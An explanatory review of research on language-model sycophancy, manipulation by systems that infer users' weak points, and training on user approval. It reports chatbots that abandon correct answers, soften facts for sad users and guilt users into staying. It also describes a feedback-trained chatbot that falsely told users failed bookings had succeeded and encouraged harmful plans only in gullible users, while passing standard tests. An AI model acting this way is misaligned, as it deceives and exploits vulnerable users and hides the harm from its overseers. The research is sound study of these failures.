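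*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers use the word for several behaviours, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests for three of them. The first test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and the second measures how often it mirrors the user's opinions. The third covers *social sycophancy*, the excessive protection of a user's self-image, by identifying replies that validate the user's emotions, avoid direct guidance or accept the user's premise without challenge.

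Under the third test, a reply that says "that sounds exhausting" and then gives the right answer could count as sycophantic. The labelling rule in *SyPS* (2026) is narrower, counting empathy as sycophantic only if the reply also validates the user's framing or conclusion. That rule better fits the distinction between tone and content, but it can be hard to apply. Annotators disagreed most about sympathetic replies that did not clearly endorse the user's view and replies that partly agreed and then added qualifications. Users may also find these replies hard to interpret.

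### When an opinion is evidence

A model that never changed its answer would not be ideal either. If a chatbot doubts that two drugs interact and a pharmacist says that they do, the chatbot should become less doubtful, because pharmacists are usually right about such things. Bayes' rule says by how much:

odds after hearing the opinion = odds before × P(opinion | claim is true) / P(opinion | claim is false)

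Suppose the chatbot starts with a 20% probability that the drugs interact, which is odds of 0.25. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that pharmacists say "these interact" in 90% of the cases where it is true and 10% of the cases where it is false. Hearing it from a pharmacist then multiplies the odds by 9, to 2.25, which is a probability of 69%. If customers who half remember a leaflet say it in 60% of true cases and 40% of false ones, hearing it from one of them multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the probability rises to 27%.

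A chatbot would defer too much if it raised its estimate to 69% for the customer, and too little if it stayed at 20% for the pharmacist. Moving to 69% would be a mistake even if the customer turned out to be right, because the chatbot could not have known that from a half-remembered leaflet. Likewise, it should give "I'm certain" extra weight only to the extent that people who say it are right more often.

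Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use this idea to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating. They asked models for the probability of various outcomes, such as how a negotiation would end or whether people in a given country would find an action acceptable. In one condition the question mentioned nobody's opinion. In the second, someone with a common first name believed in the outcome. In the third, the user did ("I believe..."). The shift from the first condition to the second shows how far the model treats a stranger's opinion as evidence. Any further shift in the third condition is the excess, because only the owner of the opinion has changed:

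excess = ln[p(user) / (1 − p(user))] − ln[p(stranger) / (1 − p(stranger))]

If a chatbot gave a claim a 27% probability when a stranger asserted it and 69% when the user did, with no reason to think the user was better informed, the excess shift toward the user's view would be about 1.8 in natural log-odds.

All six models in the main comparison moved significantly more for the user than for a stranger, but the size of the difference varied widely. GPT-4o mini moved by 0.32 for a stranger and only 0.08 more for the user, so most of its response was ordinary updating. Llama 3.2 3B barely responded to strangers but moved by 0.62 for the user, enough to turn a 50% estimate into 65%.

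The method assumes that the user and the stranger are equally reliable. That is fair in these tasks, which give no reason to trust one over the other. In real conversations, users often know more than a stranger about the subject of their question, so part of the excess would be justified.

Atwell and colleagues also asked each model to estimate the probabilities used in Bayes' rule, then calculated what it should have concluded from those estimates. The user's opinion moved models further from that conclusion when they had already overreacted to the evidence, and closer to it when they had underreacted. The improvement in the second case doesn't justify sycophancy, because the user's influence was unrelated to the strength of the evidence.

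They then trained the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, on answers consistent with its own estimates. Its excess fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but roughly two-thirds of that drop came from its response to strangers, which rose from about zero to 0.66. The model had mostly learned to treat users and strangers alike rather than to be hard to sway.

### Experts, confident users and bare suggestions

Models may also give way because they don't know the answer. To test this, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, put medical, economics and business questions to seven models, up to 100 times each. They measured how much each model's answers varied using *entropy*:

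H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of runs that produced a given answer. H is 0 if the model always chose the same answer, and 1 if it chose two answers equally often. The researchers then suggested a new, wrong answer and asked the model to either keep its choice or switch. The table shows how often the models switched, on average.

| Questions | Model had always given the same answer | Model's answers had varied |
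| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Some individual differences were much larger. Llama 3.3 70B switched its answer on 7% of the economics questions it had answered consistently and 77% of the others. The researchers call switching on consistently answered questions "pure sycophancy", which is a little strong, because a model that consistently gives a wrong answer can still have good reason to reconsider it. The switching rates on the other questions show how easily the woman and a robot that can't read the label could end up confirming each other's guesses.

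Guo and colleagues also varied the wording of the suggestion. The neutral version asked the model to consider an alternative, the assertive one began "I believe the correct answer is", and the authoritative one attributed the alternative to the attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Models generally switched answers more often as the wording became more authoritative. On the economics questions, authoritative wording made Mistral and Qwen models more likely to switch even from answers they had given every time. With GPT-5.4, it changed only how switching increased with the model's uncertainty.

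The expert in the prompt is someone other than the user, though the researchers describe this as a response to the user's perceived expertise. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of users' claims about themselves. It gave seven small models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong answer, and the models agreed with that answer 64% of the time on average. The rate was almost the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert, such as a professor of computer science, and no model's rate varied by more than 4.4 percentage points. The models' internal activity was also much the same for beginners and experts, which suggests that the models had not encoded the claim as important.

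Newer and larger models do respond to credibility. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on questions each model could answer correctly. Claims from apparently credible sources, such as a textbook or an expert, changed the models' answers far more often than the user's opinion did. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually adopted the source's.

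These results conflict on whether authority matters, and there are two plausible explanations. The 2025 results came from small models, some dating from 2022 and 2023, which may have been unable to use the information. Or models may discount people's claims about their own expertise but trust a report of what an expert said. Testing both kinds of credential on the same frontier models would help settle the question.

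The studies agree more on whether models defer to users more than to other people. The small models followed "I believe" more than "They believe", as in BASIL, and the frontier models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. But Shapira and colleagues doubt that the models are trying to please. When they told a model that only a private grader would see its answer, the user's mistake misled it about as often as before. This is good evidence that the model doesn't flatter only when the user will see its answer. But training on users' approval could still have created a habit of agreement that persists whoever reads the answer.

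A third line of work suggests that the mere mention of an answer matters most. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates what users do, such as asking again or saying "that's wrong", from any answer they supply. On 81 questions that Qwen2.5 7B had got wrong and still got wrong when asked again, further repetition corrected two answers. Starting a new chat or offering the option to abstain corrected none. Supplying the correct answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the phrasing. Supplying plausible wrong answers also displaced many correct ones.

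Objecting without offering an alternative made the models' answers unstable but rarely corrected them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes an earlier result consistent with this, in which asking only "are you sure?" reversed 46% of classifications across ten models.

Tran's models were mostly small and open, and his questions had short factual answers. If the finding holds more widely, hesitation protects people less than they might hope, because "The white one, I think?" suggests an answer to the model just as "It's the white one" does. But the suggested answer can't be the whole explanation, because Guo and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues kept it constant and the models still responded to who had supposedly endorsed it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* also cites evidence that sycophancy scores change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion.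 Someone who wants an independent opinion should probably ask without suggesting an answer.

Guo and colleagues propose that an assistant for physicians should accept correction more readily, while one for patients should hold its ground. This makes sense for a disputed diagnosis, but a patient knows best whether her tablets make her dizzy, whatever her medical training. A system should weigh a person's word by what they are in a position to know about the particular claim.

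### Sad users and warm models

A user's mood, unlike their opinion, is usually not evidence about the answer to their question. For example, a user's sadness does not make it more likely that the Earth is flat.

The main evidence that mood can affect answers comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026). The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They then tested the models on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions, sometimes adding a sentence expressing the user's feelings or a mistaken belief.

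| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The 7.4-point increase is the average for plain questions across models and tasks, while the abstract gives larger increases of 10 to 30 points. Sadness had the clearest effect on the gap between warm and original models, and anger and happiness did not significantly change it. The gap narrowed when users deferred to the model, so not every sign of vulnerability widened it.

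The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives an example in its summary. When asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack, most models respond that this is a hoax, while a warm model might describe coughing as an interesting response. The warm model's answer differs in content, though the difference could be mistaken for politeness.

Several checks suggest that warmth was the cause. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on one test, so most had not simply become less capable. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to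 be warm, rather than training it to be, had smaller and less consistent effects.

The rewriting is harder to rule out as a cause. The researchers checked only a random sample of 50 rewritten messages, so GPT-4o may have softened some facts in the rest, and the models would have learned to do the same. But that would still be a way for warmth to reduce accuracy. A developer who asks for a friendlier style could get vaguer facts without noticing, particularly if the model still scores well on standard tests.

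Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn this from people, who often soften hard truths or tell white lies to preserve a relationship. If so, better examples might help, such as replies from skilled therapists who disagree kindly, but nobody has shown that this works. The five models are now old, so the size of the effect in current products is uncertain. The experiment used stated feelings, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", but a system that inferred sadness from a voice could make the same error with someone who was only tired.

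### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally released a more sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

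The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guided training. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general. OpenAI made this early assessment a week after the release and did not report testing each change separately.

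Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. None of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it will add such tests, and that it will treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the numbers look good. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

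Users' approval was a poor guide because the people who rate a reply are often those it has just agreed with. This matters most for personal advice, which OpenAI said had become a much more common use than a year earlier. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research in which AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

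### How current models score

Recent models differ greatly. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far a model's support for a claim follows the user's. They wrote prompts about 349 factual claims, some sounding convinced and others sceptical, and removed prompts that contained new evidence. Other language models then judged how probable each prompt and each reply made the claim sound. The score is 100 times the slope β in this equation:

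logit(probability in the reply) = α + β × logit(probability in the prompt)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and α accounts for some claims being more plausible than others. At a score of 0, the reply does not depend on the user's attitude. At a score of 28, a user who goes from undecided to 90% convinced would move the reply from 50% to about 65%.

On the August 2026 leaderboard, the developers' flagship models scored from about 0 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai) in ordinary conversation. All of them did worse when the user set a task that took the claim for granted, even though Botas and colleagues kept only tasks in which the truth clearly mattered. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19, and the highest flagship score was 70. At a score of 70, the same change in the user would move the reply from 50% to 82%. A user who asks whether a mistaken claim is true may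 therefore get a franker reply than one who asks for a leaflet based on it.

The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact scores. Two language models wrote the prompts, and every tested model scored between 8 and 22 points higher in conversation on prompts from one than on prompts from the other. A score near zero is therefore an average over these prompts, and other users could get different results.

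A model can also get a low sycophancy score by ignoring everyone. To test for this, Shapira and colleagues included questions that a model had got wrong and gave it the right answer. Opus 5 adopted that answer 21% of the time when the user suggested it and 27% of the time when a credible source did, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected most of the corrections from credible sources. Neither model distinguished sharply between a user's guess and a credible source. Telling models to resist the user also made them less willing to follow reliable sources.

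Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Overcorrecting for sycophancy by discouraging people is also a problem. The drop in sycophancy doesn't contradict the 78%, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still give way often on a different test.

Some models respond to a user's false belief by becoming less definite. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, asked three Chinese models 12,165 yes-or-no questions and allowed "uncertain" as an answer. When the user stated a false belief, DeepSeek without its reasoning mode changed 12% of its correct answers to wrong ones and another 18% to "uncertain". An instruction to judge independently raised Qwen's accuracy, by 7 points in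 one setting. It did not raise DeepSeek's or Doubao's, and it sometimes changed correct answers to "uncertain". A test that counted only agreement with the user would miss these changes to "uncertain", even though they leave the false belief uncorrected.

### Softening a truth for someone who seems fragile

In all these failures, a model's answers change with the user's confidence or mood without anyone wanting them to. A designer could also choose to have an assistant sometimes withhold the truth for the user's sake.

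Suppose a man whose wife died of cancer last month asks a chatbot whether an earlier scan would have saved her. From what he has described, it probably would have.

There is a serious case for not simply answering "probably yes." The answer can no longer help her, and he may be in no condition to take it in. Hearing it bluntly at midnight could also leave him believing he is to blame for her death, which is false if nobody had reason to order a scan at the time. Accuracy depends partly on what the listener ends up believing, so a reply that begins with what he and her doctors could have known may inform him better than a probability. A kind friend might say only that much and wait for him to ask again. Most people have been treated this way and don't feel deceived by it.

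However, he asked a direct question, and his reason isn't clear. He may be deciding whether to complain to the hospital or whether his daughter should have a scan herself. A friend who waits can raise the subject next week, but he may never use the chatbot again, so if it delays the answer, he may never get it. The chatbot is also guessing that he is fragile, and machines are not good at such guesses. If it applied the same policy to everyone who sounded sad, people who were grieving or ill would routinely get worse information, often when they had important decisions to make.

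Softening answers also undermines honest reassurance. Suppose an earlier scan would have made no difference and the chatbot tells him so. If he knows that it gives that answer to people who seem upset, he can't take comfort from it, because it might have told him the same thing even if an earlier scan would have helped.

A reasonable test is whether the user would endorse the adaptation if told about it. This test is stricter than checking whether a method would still work if the user knew about it, since a person can know about a policy and resent it. Gentle wording passes easily, because few people would object to learning that a chatbot had chosen its words carefully when they sounded upset. Leaving out survival statistics that a patient didn't ask for would probably pass too, but keeping quiet about an inherited risk to his daughter would not.

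A chatbot can acceptably delay an answer if it is open about doing so. It could tell the user that his question has a medical answer and offer to go through it now or another time, so that he knows there is something to come back to. If it changed the subject instead, he would think he had heard all there was.

A comforting falsehood is the hardest case, because some people would approve of being told one. A year later, the man might be glad the chatbot had told him that nothing could have saved her. Others would be furious, and the chatbot can't tell in advance how he would react. It would be guessing that he'd be grateful, and a wrong guess would hurt him.

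In all these cases, whoever applies the test has to imagine what the user would say, and a company can easily imagine that its users would approve of whatever it already does. Asking users is better, but responding to a painful question with "Are you sure you want to know?" gives the answer away. An assistant could instead ask early on how direct the person would like it to be, and let them change their mind later. Someone who chose gentleness would have agreed to careful wording and a slower pace, but not to false answers, and certainly not to a robot that let them swallow the wrong tablet to spare their feelings.

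## Manipulation by systems that know a user's weak points

A chatbot that estimates how deeply a man is grieving and softens the truth for him is at least meant to help him. Someone who wanted his money could build a system that used the same estimate to ask for it when he was at his lowest and might agree to almost anything that promised relief. Most people would call this manipulation, but they might find it harder to explain what makes it so, or why a tutor that cheers up a discouraged pupil isn't doing the same thing.

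### Three accounts and three cases

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Someone who persuades you offers reasons or incentives openly, and someone who coerces you removes every acceptable option but one. In both cases, you know what is happening and decide with that in mind. A manipulator interferes with how you decide without your noticing, so you can't allow for it. A related article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions.

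On a second account, manipulation bypasses reason. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes a strict and a loose version of this idea. In the strict version, influence is manipulative only if it works without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. In the loose version, influence is manipulative if something other than reasons affects the decision.

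The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a third account in 1996, in which manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. For example, beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. Noggle judges the attempt by the influencer's own ideals, so a person who passes on a false rumour in good faith is not manipulating anyone.

Three cases show where the accounts differ. A tutoring program tells an unsure pupil, "Stick with it, you're close." An online shop's sales assistant notices a customer hesitating over a coat and says only one is left, when the warehouse has hundreds. A home robot has worked out that the woman with the two pill bottles does what she is told when flustered, but never tells her it has learned this.

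| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Falling short of ideals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tutor encourages an unsure pupil | No, if the pupil can easily see what the tutor is doing | Only on the loose version | Only if the tutor has no grounds for optimism |
| Shop assistant invents urgency | Yes | Not on the strict version | Yes |
| Robot hides its reading of the user | Only if it uses the reading to steer her | Depends on how it uses the reading | Depends on how it uses the reading |

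The second account does worst. On the loose version, the tutor is manipulative because encouragement works partly through feeling, and so are two of the Encyclopedia's counterexamples, a graphic warning about smoking and a job applicant who dresses smartly for an interview. The strict version is too narrow. The customer's premise is false, but she reasons perfectly well that if only one coat is left, she should decide now. Nothing has bypassed her reasoning, so the shop assistant would be innocent of manipulation.

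Noggle's account works well for the tutor and the invented shortage, but less well when everything the system says is true. Suppose only one coat really is left, and the assistant mentions this only to customers who hesitate. The customer ends up with a true belief and perhaps a reasonable sense of urgency, but she takes the remark for routine information and can't see that her hesitation prompted it. The hidden-influence account explains why she might feel used if she found out.

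The accounts differ in the same way over the company that earns a commission and so stops showing trusting users why its advice might be wrong. Each explanation it does show appeals to reason. On the hidden-influence account, the company's secret rule for when to show explanations is what makes its conduct wrong. Noggle would object if the company meant to leave users trusting the assistant more than it deserved.

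But the hidden-influence account can be too strict about secret influence that helps people. Susser and colleagues imagine friends who know that you regret your plan to drink this evening, and who post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. You stay sober, as you wanted to, but Susser and colleagues still count this as manipulation because you didn't know about the plot. By that reasoning, a tutor that secretly listened for doubt and timed its encouragement accordingly would also be suspect. Their fuller definition could exempt the tutor, since an influence is hidden only if the person couldn't easily become aware of it. Pupils expect teachers to encourage those who are struggling, and a program could say at the start of the lesson that it listens for uncertainty.

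Under any of these accounts, the robot is not manipulating her if it stays silent and does nothing with what it has inferred, because it has not influenced her, though it may have invaded her privacy. Reading the labels more slowly when she is flustered influences her without exploiting anything. But if the robot waits until she is flustered to recommend a vitamin subscription, it exploits her readiness to obey, even if everything it says about the vitamins is true.

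The hidden-influence account also has trouble explaining obvious tactics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are usually obvious to their target, yet people readily call them manipulative. Similarly, when a companion chatbot begs a lonely user not to log off, its influence is barely hidden. For this reason, some philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of pressure, and others combine the accounts. In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing someone either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness.

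Rudinow's definition of manipulation joins two halves with "or" without explaining what they have in common. Still, the second half, on exploiting a person's weak points, is the most useful definition for systems that infer users' states, because such inferences make this exploitation possible with or without secrecy. Secrecy makes it worse, since the user can't guard against it.

Most of these accounts also require an intention. A trained chatbot may have no intentions, and its developer may have wanted only satisfied customers, in which case these accounts imply that nobody manipulated the user. Intention matters for how much to blame the company, but a man whose chatbot talks him into gambling away his wages is just as badly off if nobody planned it. From the user's point of view, it makes sense to call a system's behaviour manipulative whenever it succeeds by exploiting a weakness.

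### Tricks that work on almost anyone

These definitions leave open how likely such behaviour is. It is likely, the argument goes, because a system must find a weakness to exploit it, inferring users' mental states is one way to do so, and training methods and business models reward systems for using what they find. On this argument, systems that infer users' mental states will tend to exploit their users unless something prevents it.

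Many weaknesses are so common that a system can exploit them without first looking for them in a particular user. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer. Others offered a reason to stay, demanded an answer, ignored the farewell, or described physically holding the user back.

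The share of manipulative replies to farewells was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. A language model sent the messages, although the abstract calls them "real farewells", so the figures measure how the apps treated a scripted new user, not how often real users get such replies. In records from three chatbots, including Flourish, users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations.

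The audit also can't show that a company wrote these replies to keep customers. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a possessive reply may simply have suited the character. But the large differences between apps and the absence of such replies from Flourish suggest that developers can avoid them.

The apps needed to infer little about their users. Every conversation started afresh, so they had only four short messages to learn from. The only mental state they needed to detect was a wish to leave, which the user had just disclosed.

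De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the replies work. They had 1,161 adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and told them to say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
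| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| It complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| It asks if the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| It says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five tactics had a clear effect. The paper reports that they increased engagement by up to 14 times, but the baseline was close to zero, and the most effective tactic kept people for less than a minute and a half longer. The participants also had no reason of their own to leave. An extra minute does little harm to one person, but across millions of conversations the added time would be valuable to a company that sells advertising.

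The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept typing after saying goodbye, and in 75% of them the person said again that they were leaving. Many did so politely, as if the program might be hurt. Hinting that the program had one more thing to say worked by making people curious. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint made them more curious than a neutral goodbye did, but they didn't expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation more. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

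So a system can exploit politeness and curiosity without a user model or a lasting relationship. The first step of the argument holds only for weaknesses that only some people have, such as a gambling habit or unusual trust in a chatbot. Exploiting those efficiently requires finding out who has them.

### What knowing the user adds

A system's ability to infer such weaknesses depends partly on how much data it has. A single pause or message is poor evidence, but days of observation may reveal more. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) describes a method for inferring people's motives from records of what they do on a computer. A language model first writes down plain observations, for example that a user keeps switching between note-taking apps. It then groups observations that recur or conflict, suggests a motive for each group, and repeats the process on the results. Two observations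 that mean little separately can lead the model to claim that someone takes on too much work or is anxious about showing a draft to colleagues.

Raters scored these inferences on a scale from −3 to 3. The inferences averaged 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for an earlier method, and 1.30 for accuracy, compared with 1.72, so they were deeper but perhaps slightly less reliable. Zhao and colleagues also built an assistant that used the inferences. They observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days and found that the assistant met the participants' underlying needs better. It might, for example, protect time for learning in an overcommitted student's calendar. Nobody tested whether the same knowledge would help to exploit the student, but an essay-writing service could use a forecast of when she will be most desperate.

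*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test of whether personal information makes a model more persuasive. In the study, 900 people each debated a question, such as whether pupils should wear uniforms, with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher after debating an informed GPT-4 than after debating an uninformed human. This means the informed GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two in 64% of the comparisons that were not ties (1.81 / 2.81).

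The experiment shows that an informed GPT-4 can outdo uninformed people in a short debate, but not that the information was the reason. GPT-4 without the information did not differ significantly from a human. The original article reported that the informed GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than the uninformed one, but that result came from a calculation error. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that the difference was not significant (p = .07). The information raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with a plausible range from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. Human debaters who received the same information did no better than those who didn't.

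Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had about 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with language models. They tried three ways of using personal information:

- putting the person's initial opinion, and the reasons they gave for it, into the model's instructions
- training the model on past conversations together with those details and nine facts such as age and party
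- training a second model on the same data to choose whichever reply it predicted would persuade this person most

The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence had a much larger effect, adding 2.3 points over simply telling it to be persuasive. It also made some models less truthful. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% under other instructions to 62%.

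After the correction, the two experiments hardly conflict. Salvi and colleagues' results are consistent with a very small benefit as well as a large one. Hackenburg and colleagues had about 85 times as many participants and could measure a small benefit precisely. The experiments used different measures, so their effect sizes can't be compared exactly.

The tasks may explain any remaining difference. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so choosing the right argument for the listener may have mattered more. In the larger study, a model could make more than twenty factual claims in a conversation, and some of them would probably suit almost anyone.

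The kind of information may matter too. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that single messages written by ChatGPT to match a person's psychological profile influenced people significantly more than messages that were not personalised. A later paper, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, suggested that personalisation might help more in conversation, but Hackenburg and colleagues' results give that idea little support, at least for politics.

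These results count against the common fear that an AI system with personal data on each voter could write arguments that few could resist. They are weaker evidence about the use of weak points, because none of the conversation experiments told the model that someone was lonely, exhausted or trying not to gamble. Knowing someone's age and party is very different from knowing when they are likely to comply. A small average effect is also only partly reassuring, because it could hide a large effect on a few people. If personalisation did nothing for 98% of participants and moved the other 2% by 20 points, the average would rise by 0.4 points, about what Hackenburg and colleagues observed. There is no evidence that this happened.

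The second step of the argument should therefore be that knowing about users can help a system choose whom to exploit and when, even if it does little to improve the wording of a message.

### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that training can produce this kind of selection. The researchers studied what a chatbot would learn when trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They simulated the users because real ones would have been expensive to recruit and might have been harmed.

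They began with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. In some, a user asked for a kind of therapy or for advice about a risky choice. In others, the user wanted to book a ticket or talk about politics. The chatbot replied, and a language model playing the user rated the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers used the average of the possible ratings, weighted by how probable the simulated user made each one:

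reward = Σ r × p(r), for r from 1 to 10

They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as having earned a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as having earned a thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, and repeated the process with the new version.

In the first experiments, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, and the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. When the booking system failed, the chatbot told users their booking had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error. In the therapy conversations, it encouraged whatever the user was tempted to do. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of selling medicines from her workplace to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and compared it to a temporary loan.

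Few real people would reward a therapist for that, so in the therapy setting the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that they would give high ratings to harmful encouragement. The chatbot saw notes about each user's character, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

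Simple arithmetic shows why rarity offers so little protection. Let q be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the chatbot can see. Let G be the rating it gains from a harmful reply if the user is gameable, and L the rating it loses if not. The harmful reply pays when:

q × G > (1 − q) × L

If G and L are equal, the harmful reply raises expected approval only when q exceeds 50%. With no clues about the user, q is only 2%, so the harmful reply greatly lowers expected approval. But suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain phrase appears in the notes of 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others. Among users with that phrase, q is about 65% (0.018 / 0.0278), so the harmful reply raises expected approval. Training on approval therefore rewards the chatbot for telling the two groups apart, and the better it does so, the smaller the minority it can gain approval by harming.

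The notes made this easy, so Williams and colleagues tried less obvious clues in tests where half the users were gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful at first. This weakens an obvious argument for critics of the second step, that machines don't understand people well enough to find their weak points, because a system doesn't need to understand a weakness if it can detect a trait that tends to accompany it.

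In another version, both kinds of user opened with the same message, and the chatbot had to tell them apart as the conversation continued. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. The chatbot still exploited gameable users despite being poor at identifying them, and its mistakes also harmed people who would not have rewarded the behavior.

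Two remedies worked only in part. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce the harm even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests could have thought the problem was solved. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on these tests even without the safety examples, because the tests contained nothing to trigger the targeted behaviour.

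The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the therapy setting the chatbot could still learn to be harmful from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, it stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users might never notice that they were being dissuaded, whereas they would eventually have discovered that a booking had failed.

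The researchers also had a model write private notes before replying, and in them it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The notes are weak evidence of self-deception or cunning, because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and the researchers had pressed the model hard, in its instructions, to explain its motives. The changes in behaviour are the stronger finding. Harmful behaviour increased in larger models too, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

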